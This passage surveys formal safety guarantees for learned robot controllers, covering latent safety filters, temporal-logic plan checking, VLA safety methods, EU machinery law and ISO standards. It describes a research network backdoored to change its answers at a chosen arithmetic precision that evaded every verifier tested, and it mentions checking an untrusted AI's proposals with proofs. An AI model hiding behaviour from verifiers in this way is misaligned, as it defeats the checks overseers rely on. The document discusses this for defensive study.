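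Four failures in 15 runs are weak evidence, though. The binomial formula gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 51 per cent on the spill rate. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value can each be wrong. The filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The encoder probably recognised them as bags of sweets, while the transition model had never learned how they move.

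### When the predicted future is impossible

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a certain forbidden region. When they used the model to predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A safety value computed from such predictions wrongly indicates that driving into the region is harmless.

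Their repair, UNISafe, trains several extra networks to predict the next latent state. Where training data are plentiful the networks agree, and where there are none they tend to disagree. UNISafe treats strong disagreement as a failure in its own right, so the safety value steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. In 1,000 simulated runs, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three:

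| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, using runs held back from training. This limits false alarms, in which the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one. The guarantee doesn't cover how often the filter misses an unfamiliar transition, because that would require examples of situations nobody has recorded. Seo and colleagues therefore claim an assurance for this one component, not for the whole filter.

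Networks trained on the same data can also make the same error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car's positions and steering commands were all familiar from training, so the networks' disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's filter, published in September 2026, instead compares each prediction with what the cameras then show. It records recent errors and draws a ball around the next predicted latent state, with a radius that grows when the errors do. It then uses the lowest safety value found inside the ball. The error rose at once on the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

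They prove a bound, but on the prediction error rather than on failures. In their hardware experiments the settings were such that, with a probability of at least 75 per cent, the error exceeds the radius in at most

45 per cent + 17/T

of the steps, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, this comes to 56 per cent. The theorem therefore allows the true state to lie outside the ball more than half the time. It also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts intervening.

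The measured results are much stronger than the theorem. The robot had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and Cao and Bansal replayed recorded successes and failures through four filters, in 480 runs total. When they fed the filters outdated images, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the next best. However, the method becomes cautious only after detecting an error, so a robot carrying soup may spill it on the first slip.

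### What the encoder throws away

A filter that works on latent states can only use the information the encoder keeps. Training an encoder to make the next latent state predictable does not specifically reward keeping information about a small obstacle. If the encoder discards that information, a safe scene and a dangerous one get the same latent state, and no filter that relies on that state can treat them differently.

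Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (November 2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a simulated maze. One block sat in a random place, visible to the camera but absent from the ball's position and speed readings. They prepared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They then compared three encoders, setting each filter's threshold by conformal calibration to accept at most 2 per cent of dangerous actions:

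| What the encoder trained on | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Scene pairs judged correctly | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 30% | 15% | 0% | 39% |
| Prediction and safety labels | 32% | 12% | 10% | 32% |
| Safety labels alone | 16% | 3% | 86% | 72% |

The encoder trained on prediction kept no information about the block. Its filter still met the 2 per cent limit because the limit applies to the average over all dangerous actions. Many of those actions involve the walls, and the ball's position and speed help to predict them. The average alone would not show that the filter had no information about the block.

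Over-caution has the same cause. When a safe and a dangerous action look alike to a filter, it can't reject the dangerous one without rejecting the safe one too. Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells and calculating the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with a dangerous one. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe actions to reject every dangerous action in the data. The share was 96 to 97 per cent for the encoder trained on prediction and 44 to 46 per cent for the one trained on safety labels alone. The filters they deployed can distinguish actions within a cell, so they refused fewer safe actions.

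Adding the safety labels to the world model's training objective hardly helped, probably because the encoder was still trained mainly for prediction. A separate encoder avoided this trade-off between prediction and safety, and the planner reached as many goals with it as with no filter. These results come from one maze and one world model, so the percentages may not carry over to other robots.

This filter has the strongest guarantee of those described so far: a bound on the probability of accepting a dangerous action. The bound holds only if the dangerous actions met in use resemble those in the calibration data, which were random pushes, unlike a planner's. Bounding the probability of leaving the safe set also requires a backup that reliably preserves safety. Braking does this in the maze, but a robot with a tilted bowl may have no such backup.

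All these filters use a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change it by supplying an image of what to avoid, such as clutter swept into a particular corner of a table. The filter then keeps the robot's latent state sufficiently different from that image. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate the threshold on pairs of images labelled as similar or not, so the statistical guarantee concerns recognising the failure. They apply the same threshold to the learned safety value, assuming its errors are small, but this step has no guarantee.

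### Checking a plan against temporal-logic rules

The other response is to leave the pixels alone and check the robot's plan. Many robots use a large language model to turn an instruction into a short list of actions, such as

goto(kitchen), pick(soup), goto(table), place(soup).

These are symbols again, so software can check them against a formula. *GARV* by Das, Ranjan and colleagues (October 2026) describes two earlier systems that do this. Safety Chip encodes prohibitions in temporal logic and filters out actions that would break them. RoboGuard uses general safety rules and a map of labelled places to produce formulas that suit the present surroundings, then checks proposed actions against them. A language model produces these formulas, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026).

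Suppose the rule is to stay out of the children's play corner while carrying soup:

□(carrying ⇒ ¬play_corner).

The plan above doesn't list the play corner, so a monitor that checks only the listed actions accepts it. But if the shortest way from the kitchen to the table runs through the play corner, the navigation software will send the robot through it. The robot then breaks the rule even though the formula is right and the monitor works correctly.

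GARV closes this gap with what Das and colleagues call an action contract, a list of everything each action may do on the map. For goto(table), this means every route the navigation software might choose. GARV then works much like the product of an MDP and an automaton:

1. It tracks the robot's place on the map, the state of the rule's monitor and the current position in the plan.
2. It follows every movement that the contract allows, and updates the monitor at each one.
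3. If no path leads to a violation and the plan can finish, it certifies the plan.
4. If some path does, it reports that path. When the robot can be made to follow a chosen route, GARV also looks for the cheapest safe one, here perhaps a detour through the hall.

Checking one route isn't enough if the software may select another. In one test, two routes were equally short but only one was safe, so GARV did not certify the plan, even though the default route was safe.

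Das and colleagues tried the idea on RoboGuard with plans from SPINE, a planner based on a language model. In 14 cases, RoboGuard correctly accepted five plans and blocked two. In two other cases, it accepted a plan that went through a forbidden construction area. The remaining five produced no verdict because SPINE wrote its "inspect" actions in a format that RoboGuard's checker couldn't read.

GARV's certificate is "model-relative" because it is a proof about the map and the contract. A missing connection, an outdated map or an undocumented side effect of an action can invalidate it, and so can navigation software that picks a route the contract doesn't list. All the tests used fixed maps and no physical robot. When a region was always forbidden, deleting it from the map and finding the shortest remaining route worked as well as GARV's more elaborate search in all 90 comparisons. GARV's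 search is useful for rules that depend on what has happened so far, such as one that lets the soup robot cross the play corner on its way to the kitchen but not on its way back.

### Policies that turn images and words into motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single large network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands, often several steps at a time. It has no separate plan to check. Researchers have tried to make VLAs safer by changing their training, giving them the rule they should follow as an input, and screening their output.

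**SafeVLA** changes the training objective. Li and colleagues describe it as a constrained MDP with a limit on each of several safety costs, so it has the weaknesses of any expected-cost constraint. Training with this objective gives no proof about the finished network, so any claim that SafeVLA is safer depends on measurement.

**Logic-VLA** takes a formula in signal temporal logic as an extra input, so the user can change the rule without retraining. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026), in *Logic-VLA*, first trained it to imitate runs that satisfied a given formula. They then showed it pairs of similar runs, one satisfying the formula and one violating it, and trained it to prefer the first. They compared this with adding the formula's robustness score to the training objective. The table shows the results for a simulated drone on 60 combinations of task, formula and surroundings, with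 ten runs each:

| Training | Formula satisfied | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No formula | 41.3% | 90.5% |
| Imitation only | 61.7% | 87.2% |
| Imitation and robustness score | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| The same, with double weight on the score | 78.8% | 45.0% |
| Imitation and preference pairs | 82.0% | 89.0% |

The robustness score made the drone neglect its task because the score keeps rising with the margin after the drone has satisfied the formula. Preference pairs only distinguish satisfying the formula from breaking it. On formulas with structures absent from training, satisfaction rose from 56.8 to 82.0 per cent, so the policy had not simply memorised the rules. This is a large measured improvement but not a guarantee, since the drone still broke the formula in 18 per cent of runs. The formulas also referred only to the drone's coordinates, which the simulator provides exactly, whereas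 a rule about people would also need a detector.

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) trains a network to predict whether each short sequence of actions is valid before the robot executes it. If the network predicts that a sequence is invalid, the robot draws a new one. Over four sets of simulated manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 30.79 to 37.62 per cent. Drawing extra sequences at random brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from the screening.

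Pre-VLA improved measured task success, and only 2 per cent of invalid sequences passed its check on test data. That figure is not a safety bound, because "valid" here means that a value network from earlier reinforcement learning, adjusted for later failures, gave the sequence a high enough score. Any flaw in the reward behind that score therefore carries over to the monitor. The monitor is also inactive for the first 20 steps, and if every candidate fails the check, the robot executes the one with the best predicted score instead of switching to a verified backup.

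**AEGIS**, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, puts a barrier-function filter after the VLA. The filter can provably prevent collisions under the usual assumptions about the model. If a vision-language model helps identify what the robot must avoid, the proof also depends on that model's output. The filter accounts only for geometry, so it can keep the soup bowl away from a lamp but does not check whether the bowl is tilted too far. Li and colleagues add that such filters often block useful actions near the boundary, which lowers task success.

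### Where the formal part ends for the soup

Suppose the household robot combines the best of these components. A language model writes the rule and the plan, GARV checks the route, and a latent safety filter monitors for spills.

| Step | What decides the outcome | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Keep hot things away from the children" becomes a formula | A language model | Human review |
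| 2. "Bring the hot soup to the table" becomes a plan | A language model | Step 3 checks the result |
| 3. The plan's possible routes satisfy the formula | A search over the map | Proof, for that map and contract |
| 4. The robot follows an approved route | Navigation software and cameras | Trials |
| 5. The robot notices a child in the hall | A learned detector | Trials |
| 6. The soup stays in the bowl | A learned world model and safety value | Trials |

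The formal part ends after step 3, when the navigation software starts turning goto(table) into movement. It also starts only once the formula in step 1 has been written, and nobody has proved that this formula matches what the household meant. The rule was about children but the formula is about the play corner, so the robot can satisfy the formula while carrying hot soup straight towards a child who has run into the hall.

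A designer can extend the formal part a little with a range sensor. The sensor measures the distance to whatever is in front without recognising it, so a barrier filter can keep the robot's base from driving into any object the sensor detects. This restores a guarantee like the cart's, with the same assumptions about brakes and sensor error.

Trials in the real house can also test whether the robot keeps to the contract. If it makes 300 trips and takes a path listed in the contract every time, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it will leave the contract on fewer than 1 per cent of similar trips. GARV has proved that every listed path satisfies the formula, so the same bound, with the same confidence, applies to trips that break the formula. Testing the formula directly would give the same figure, but the results of testing the contract can also support other rules about places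 on the same map.

A spill can't be marked as a location on the map, so those trips provide evidence about spilling only if somebody also checks the bowl. That evidence has to come from trials with soup, because a filter trained on one kind of bag of sweets failed on another.

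## Judging a claimed guarantee and certifying the robot

Suppose a supplier sells the cart as "formally verified never to hit an obstacle". The supplier has trained a policy and used a verifier to prove that the policy keeps the barrier function d − v²/4 from falling below a small margin. A buyer can find out what the proof covers by asking seven questions. The first five need only careful reading, so it makes sense to ask them before rerunning a verifier.

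| Question | Answer for the cart | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is claimed? | □clear: the distance ahead stays above zero | Docking, and people behind or beside the cart |
| Over which states? | Every start from which the cart can still brake in time, up to 3 m/s | Somebody who steps out 0.9 m ahead of a cart moving at 2 m/s |
| For how long? | Without limit | Brakes that wear out |
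| On what model? | d′ = −v, v′ = u, with a new command every 0.1 s | Any delay before a command takes effect |
| With what disturbance bounds? | None: full braking always delivers 2 m/s² | Wet floors, slopes, heavy loads, sensor errors |
| Checked by which tool? | A branch-and-bound verifier using 64-bit arithmetic | Bugs in the verifier |
| On which deployed code? | The network as it was after training | The 32-bit version on the cart's own computer |

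The fourth question deserves more care than it usually gets, because even the timing of commands can reverse a verdict, as it did for the competition's single pendulum. For the sixth question, the buyer can ask for a second run with a different tool. Verifiers have bugs, as the 2026 network-verification contest showed, so a "verified" result from a single program is weaker evidence than it seems.

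### When the cart's assumptions are wrong

The proof assumes that the cart can stop in 1 m from 2 m/s. If a braking command takes τ seconds to reach the motors, the cart coasts in the meantime and the brakes deliver b m/s², the stopping distance from speed v is

vτ + v²/(2b).

Suppose the policy commands full braking when the obstacle is 1.4 m away:

| Real cart | Stopping distance from 2 m/s | Outcome |
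|---|---|---|
| As in the proof | 1.00 m | Stops with 40 cm to spare |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 1.20 m | Stops with 20 cm to spare |
| Brakes of 1.5 m/s² | 1.33 m | Stops with 7 cm to spare |
| Both | 1.53 m | Hits the obstacle at 0.63 m/s |

An engineer who tested each change separately would see the cart stop safely each time and might conclude that it tolerates both together. The distance the cart needs rises from 1.53 m to 1.82 m if it is still carrying out an earlier command to accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay.

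Training can make wrong assumptions more dangerous. If the reward penalises time, the best policy brakes about as late as the training model allows, which leaves no spare distance if that model is wrong. To repair the guarantee, the designer has to allow for any delay from 0 to 0.1 s and any braking from 1.5 to 2 m/s², then repeat the proof, which the old policy will probably fail. Retraining with a penalty based on a more cautious barrier function, such as d − 0.1v − v²/3 for a cart that coasts during the delay, should give a policy that brakes earlier and has a better chance of passing.

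### Whether the verified network is the one that runs

Most proofs about neural networks treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built sums like these into a network that reads handwritten digits. One added neuron detects the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and a hidden mechanism changes the network's answers at the precision the attacker chose. The network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other. All ten configurations of well-known verifiers that they tried missed the hidden behaviour.

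Other versions of the network detect the order in which the computer adds numbers. One, running on a graphics processor with the software library PyTorch, got 0.11 per cent of images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed them in batches of ten. Every verifier caught that version, but none caught the hardest one, although none of the tested computers triggered it either.

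These networks had been sabotaged, but five years earlier Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had found failures in networks that nobody had tampered with. They adjusted an image's brightness until a verifier could only just prove the network's answer stable, then searched for a tiny change to the image that made the running network give a different answer.

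Rounding is a minor worry for a cart whose network was trained honestly. An error of one part in a million in the braking changes a 1 m stop by a thousandth of a millimetre. Rounding is a serious problem when the network comes from a supplier the buyer has no reason to trust, or when the proof holds by a very small margin. Engineers also often compress a network into lower-precision numbers so that it fits on a small computer. The compressed network needs its own proof because it is a different network.

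Szász and colleagues describe when a verifier could solve the problem, though they don't offer one. If the deployed computer always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier that follows that order with the same precision and rounding gives valid bounds. This condition is realistic for a small policy on a single processor. The buyer should therefore ask for a record of the exact network file, library, hardware and precision, and check that the cart runs the same combination.

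### Testing the assumptions against recorded motion

Only measurement can show how well the brakes work. Engineers can record commands, distances and speeds while the cart brakes on the floors and with the loads it will meet, then check whether the model allows each recording. If the model assumes a delay of up to 0.1 s and braking of 1.5 to 2 m/s², a cart that gets a full-braking command at 2 m/s must be moving at 1.0 to 1.4 m/s half a second later. A recording of 1.5 m/s refutes the model, unless sensor error explains the difference. Recordings that fit don't prove the model correct, but with enough of them engineers can put a statistical bound on how often it fails.

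An engineer should compare the whole motion, not just a summary of it. A cart with both faults takes 1.43 s to stop from 2 m/s. Dividing the speed by the time gives an average braking of 1.4 m/s², and a model with that braking and no delay predicts a stop in 1.43 m. The real cart needs 10 cm more because it travels at full speed during the delay, which the average hides.

The recordings should also come from the policy that will control the robot, because a model can be accurate for one policy's motions and wrong for another's, as Kushwaha and Biron found with their learned models.

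### Monitoring the assumptions in use

Brakes wear and spills make floors slippery, so a model that fitted last month's recordings may not fit today's cart. A monitor on the cart can repeat the comparison while it drives, but a faster check is less accurate. If each speed reading can be off by 0.02 m/s, two readings 0.1 s apart give the deceleration to within 0.4 m/s², which is too coarse to tell good brakes from weak ones. Readings 0.5 s apart give it to within 0.08 m/s², but by then a cart braking from 2 m/s has travelled 0.8 m.

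A monitor also can't check an assumption that the robot isn't using. If the cart normally brakes gently, its brakes could lose half their strength without any sign until the first emergency. A full-braking test in an empty space at the start of each shift would reveal the loss.

Once the monitor detects a violation, the proof no longer applies, and the cart needs a response that works without the violated assumption. The simplest response is to drive slowly. At 0.5 m/s, a cart that has a 0.1 s delay and brakes at only 1 m/s² still stops within 18 cm.

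### What European law requires

Even if the audit is complete, permission to sell the cart depends on regulatory certification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers machinery, including most robots, and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must then remove hazards by design where they can, add protection against the rest, and tell users what risk remains. The regulation doesn't cover motor vehicles or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

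An outside body has to assess the conformity of learned components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law. A typical example of a learned safety function is a camera system that detects people so that a machine can stop. This rule would probably not cover a learned policy that only does the task, behind a conventional safety filter, because the filter performs the safety function. Designers would then have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the safety function in a simple, separate component.

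It is still unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before it is sold. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, thinks it does, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training and remains when training ends. This opinion has no legal force. The European Commission is writing a guide to the Regulation and has released four chapters, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission's drafting group had not agreed on the part about AI safety functions.

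For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, the European Union adds three requirements for the control system:

- It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The first rule is close to a temporal-logic formula, □(inside the permitted space), and a proof could support it directly. All machines must also be able to identify the software they need for safe operation and keep evidence of changes to it, which helps answer the audit's last question. But none of these rules requires a mathematical proof. Under the Regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. A proof is therefore useful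 evidence, but an assessor must still judge the hazards that the formula leaves out.

The European Union is preparing more rules for learned components. In July 2026 it amended its general AI law so that machinery makers would not have to follow two overlapping sets of technical requirements. The Commission must now write the requirements for high-risk AI into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers have little detailed guidance. As of August 2026, there were no officially recognised standards on AI under the machinery rules, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP. Manufacturers may, however, use suitable standards recognised under the AI law.

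### What robot standards require

Laws state aims, and technical standards specify the numbers. A manufacturer who follows an officially recognised standard can presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* notes that the EU recognised the new edition on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive.

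The standard sets a default performance level, or required reliability, for each safety function. An emergency stop needs level c. A protective stop, such as one that a person-detecting sensor triggers, needs the stricter level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers normally calculate this rate from the known failure rates of switches, relays and processors, but a neural network has no such rates. To show by testing alone that a learned person detector meets level d, they would have to run one robot for about 340 years without a dangerous failure.

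A workable requirement can be very different from "never touch a person". ISO 10218, for example, allows robots to work beside people without a fence and to touch them, provided that the pressure and force stay below limits. The limits differ between a hand that the robot clamps and an arm that it pushes aside. To verify such a robot, a designer has to model contact force, which is much harder than modelling distance.

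Another of its rules limits the robot to 250 mm/s in reduced-speed operation, which makes the model matter less. At that speed the cart stops in 1.6 cm according to the proof and in 4.6 cm with both faults, so the wrong assumptions add 3 cm to the stopping distance instead of 53 cm.

### Humanoids and other robots that balance

A humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto somebody, so it violates the assumption in many safety standards that a machine without power is safe. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, the existing ones leave a gap for such robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

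The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for legged and wheeled robots that balance. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft out for consultation, an early stage with further votes to come. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version that began in January 2026. The draft covers only workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, so it would not apply to a household robot carrying soup. A second part, on fitting such robots into particular applications, is still to be developed.

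A learned policy and a simple filter are also harder to separate in a robot that has to balance. The cart's filter can always brake, but a humanoid has to keep balancing while it stops. If a learned policy does the balancing, safety depends on that policy even during a stop, and the policy may then count as a learned safety component. The machinery rules allow a stop that leaves the motors powered, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. When a humanoid relies on a learned policy to balance, proving that it meets this requirement is much harder than proving that a cart's brakes work.

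### How far guarantees can reach

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees well beyond obstacle avoidance in robots, to AI systems capable of large-scale harm. Their "guaranteed safe AI" would use world models that include their own uncertainty, so that a verifier can bound the probability of harm without exact knowledge of the world. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

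Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, a verification tool had shown that its software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody had proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent. Living things are far harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

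One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proposals make, because showing that a DNA machine can't produce certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. Steve Omohundro, who wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, adds in the same discussion that engineers can design systems so that verification is possible, using the models that each branch of engineering already has, rather than having to verify whatever system exists.

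For robots, this is a good reply. A proof needs a model that includes the real behaviour, but the model can be crude. The cart's proof requires a lower limit on braking and an upper limit on delay, but no theory of how rubber grips wet concrete. Dickson's side can answer that nobody can prove the limits. There may be oil on the floor, and limits wide enough to cover every possibility would leave the cart unable to move. Another participant in the same discussion points out that engineers usually overbuild to cope with effects they can't model. That works for brakes, where a stronger part is cheap, but there is no equivalent way to allow for the behaviour of a crowd.

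People's actions also limit what a designer can guarantee. A child can run into a parked cart, so no policy can guarantee that the two never touch. The designer can still try to prove that the cart is at rest when they do, or that its force stays below a limit. It is much easier to guarantee what a robot does than everything that may follow from it. In a similar software example from the same discussion, a programmer can prove that a program meets its specification but cannot specify that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server.

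The two sides disagree less about ordinary robots than they appear to. Dickson accepts that engineers may obtain guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods, and expects verification to make cars and drones safer. Dalrymple and colleagues' bound also weakens the longer the system runs. They disagree about whether anybody can measure the model's error well enough when the model has to include human bodies and minds. Nobody has done so yet, and the robot experiments in this field give little reason to expect it soon.

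Young's more theoretical objection, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, is that even simplified forms of an AI system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. This is a weaker argument against verifying robots, because NP-completeness describes only the worst case. Checking a ReLU network is also NP-complete, yet the best tool settles most of the contest's tasks. A particular robot may be easier to verify than the worst case, especially if its designer trained the policy to be easy to verify.

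### Whether cheap AI-written proofs change the answer

In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026. AI systems have since gone well beyond that, and they write long proofs in Lean that a computer can check without anyone having to trust the AI. An untrusted AI can propose a design or an action together with a proof, and a trusted system can check the proof before anything happens. Omohundro calls this pattern hugely important. The cart's safety filter already does something similar when it checks a command from an unverified network.

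Proofs that took little time and computation would remove some of the obstacles in the audit. An engineer could repeat the verification after every retraining, and verify the deployed code with its actual rounding instead of an idealised network. The engineer could also map the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. For instance, to stop from 2 m/s within 1.4 m, the cart needs brakes that deliver at least 1.43 m/s² if there is no delay, and at least 1.67 m/s² if there is a 0.1 s delay. A monitor that measures the brakes could then use this map to check whether the guarantee still holds.

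They would not supply the measurements. Dickson conceded that AI would probably help with proofs, but argued that the difficult parts were modelling the world, specifying harm and collecting data about the present state of things. This still looks right for robots. Nobody can learn from a proof that the floor is wet, however easy the proof is to produce. AI may well help to build better models, but somebody has to test them on the actual machine. Dickson also asks how buyers can know that their machine is the one the proof describes, and the sabotaged digit readers show that this is a serious question.

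In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. For a robot maker, the more immediate danger is a correct proof of the wrong requirement. The capture-the-flag study found that people tend to approve specifications even when the specifications are wrong. If proofs come to take almost no effort, a company could produce hundreds of verified formulas for one robot, and reviewers would have to check all of them for mistakes.
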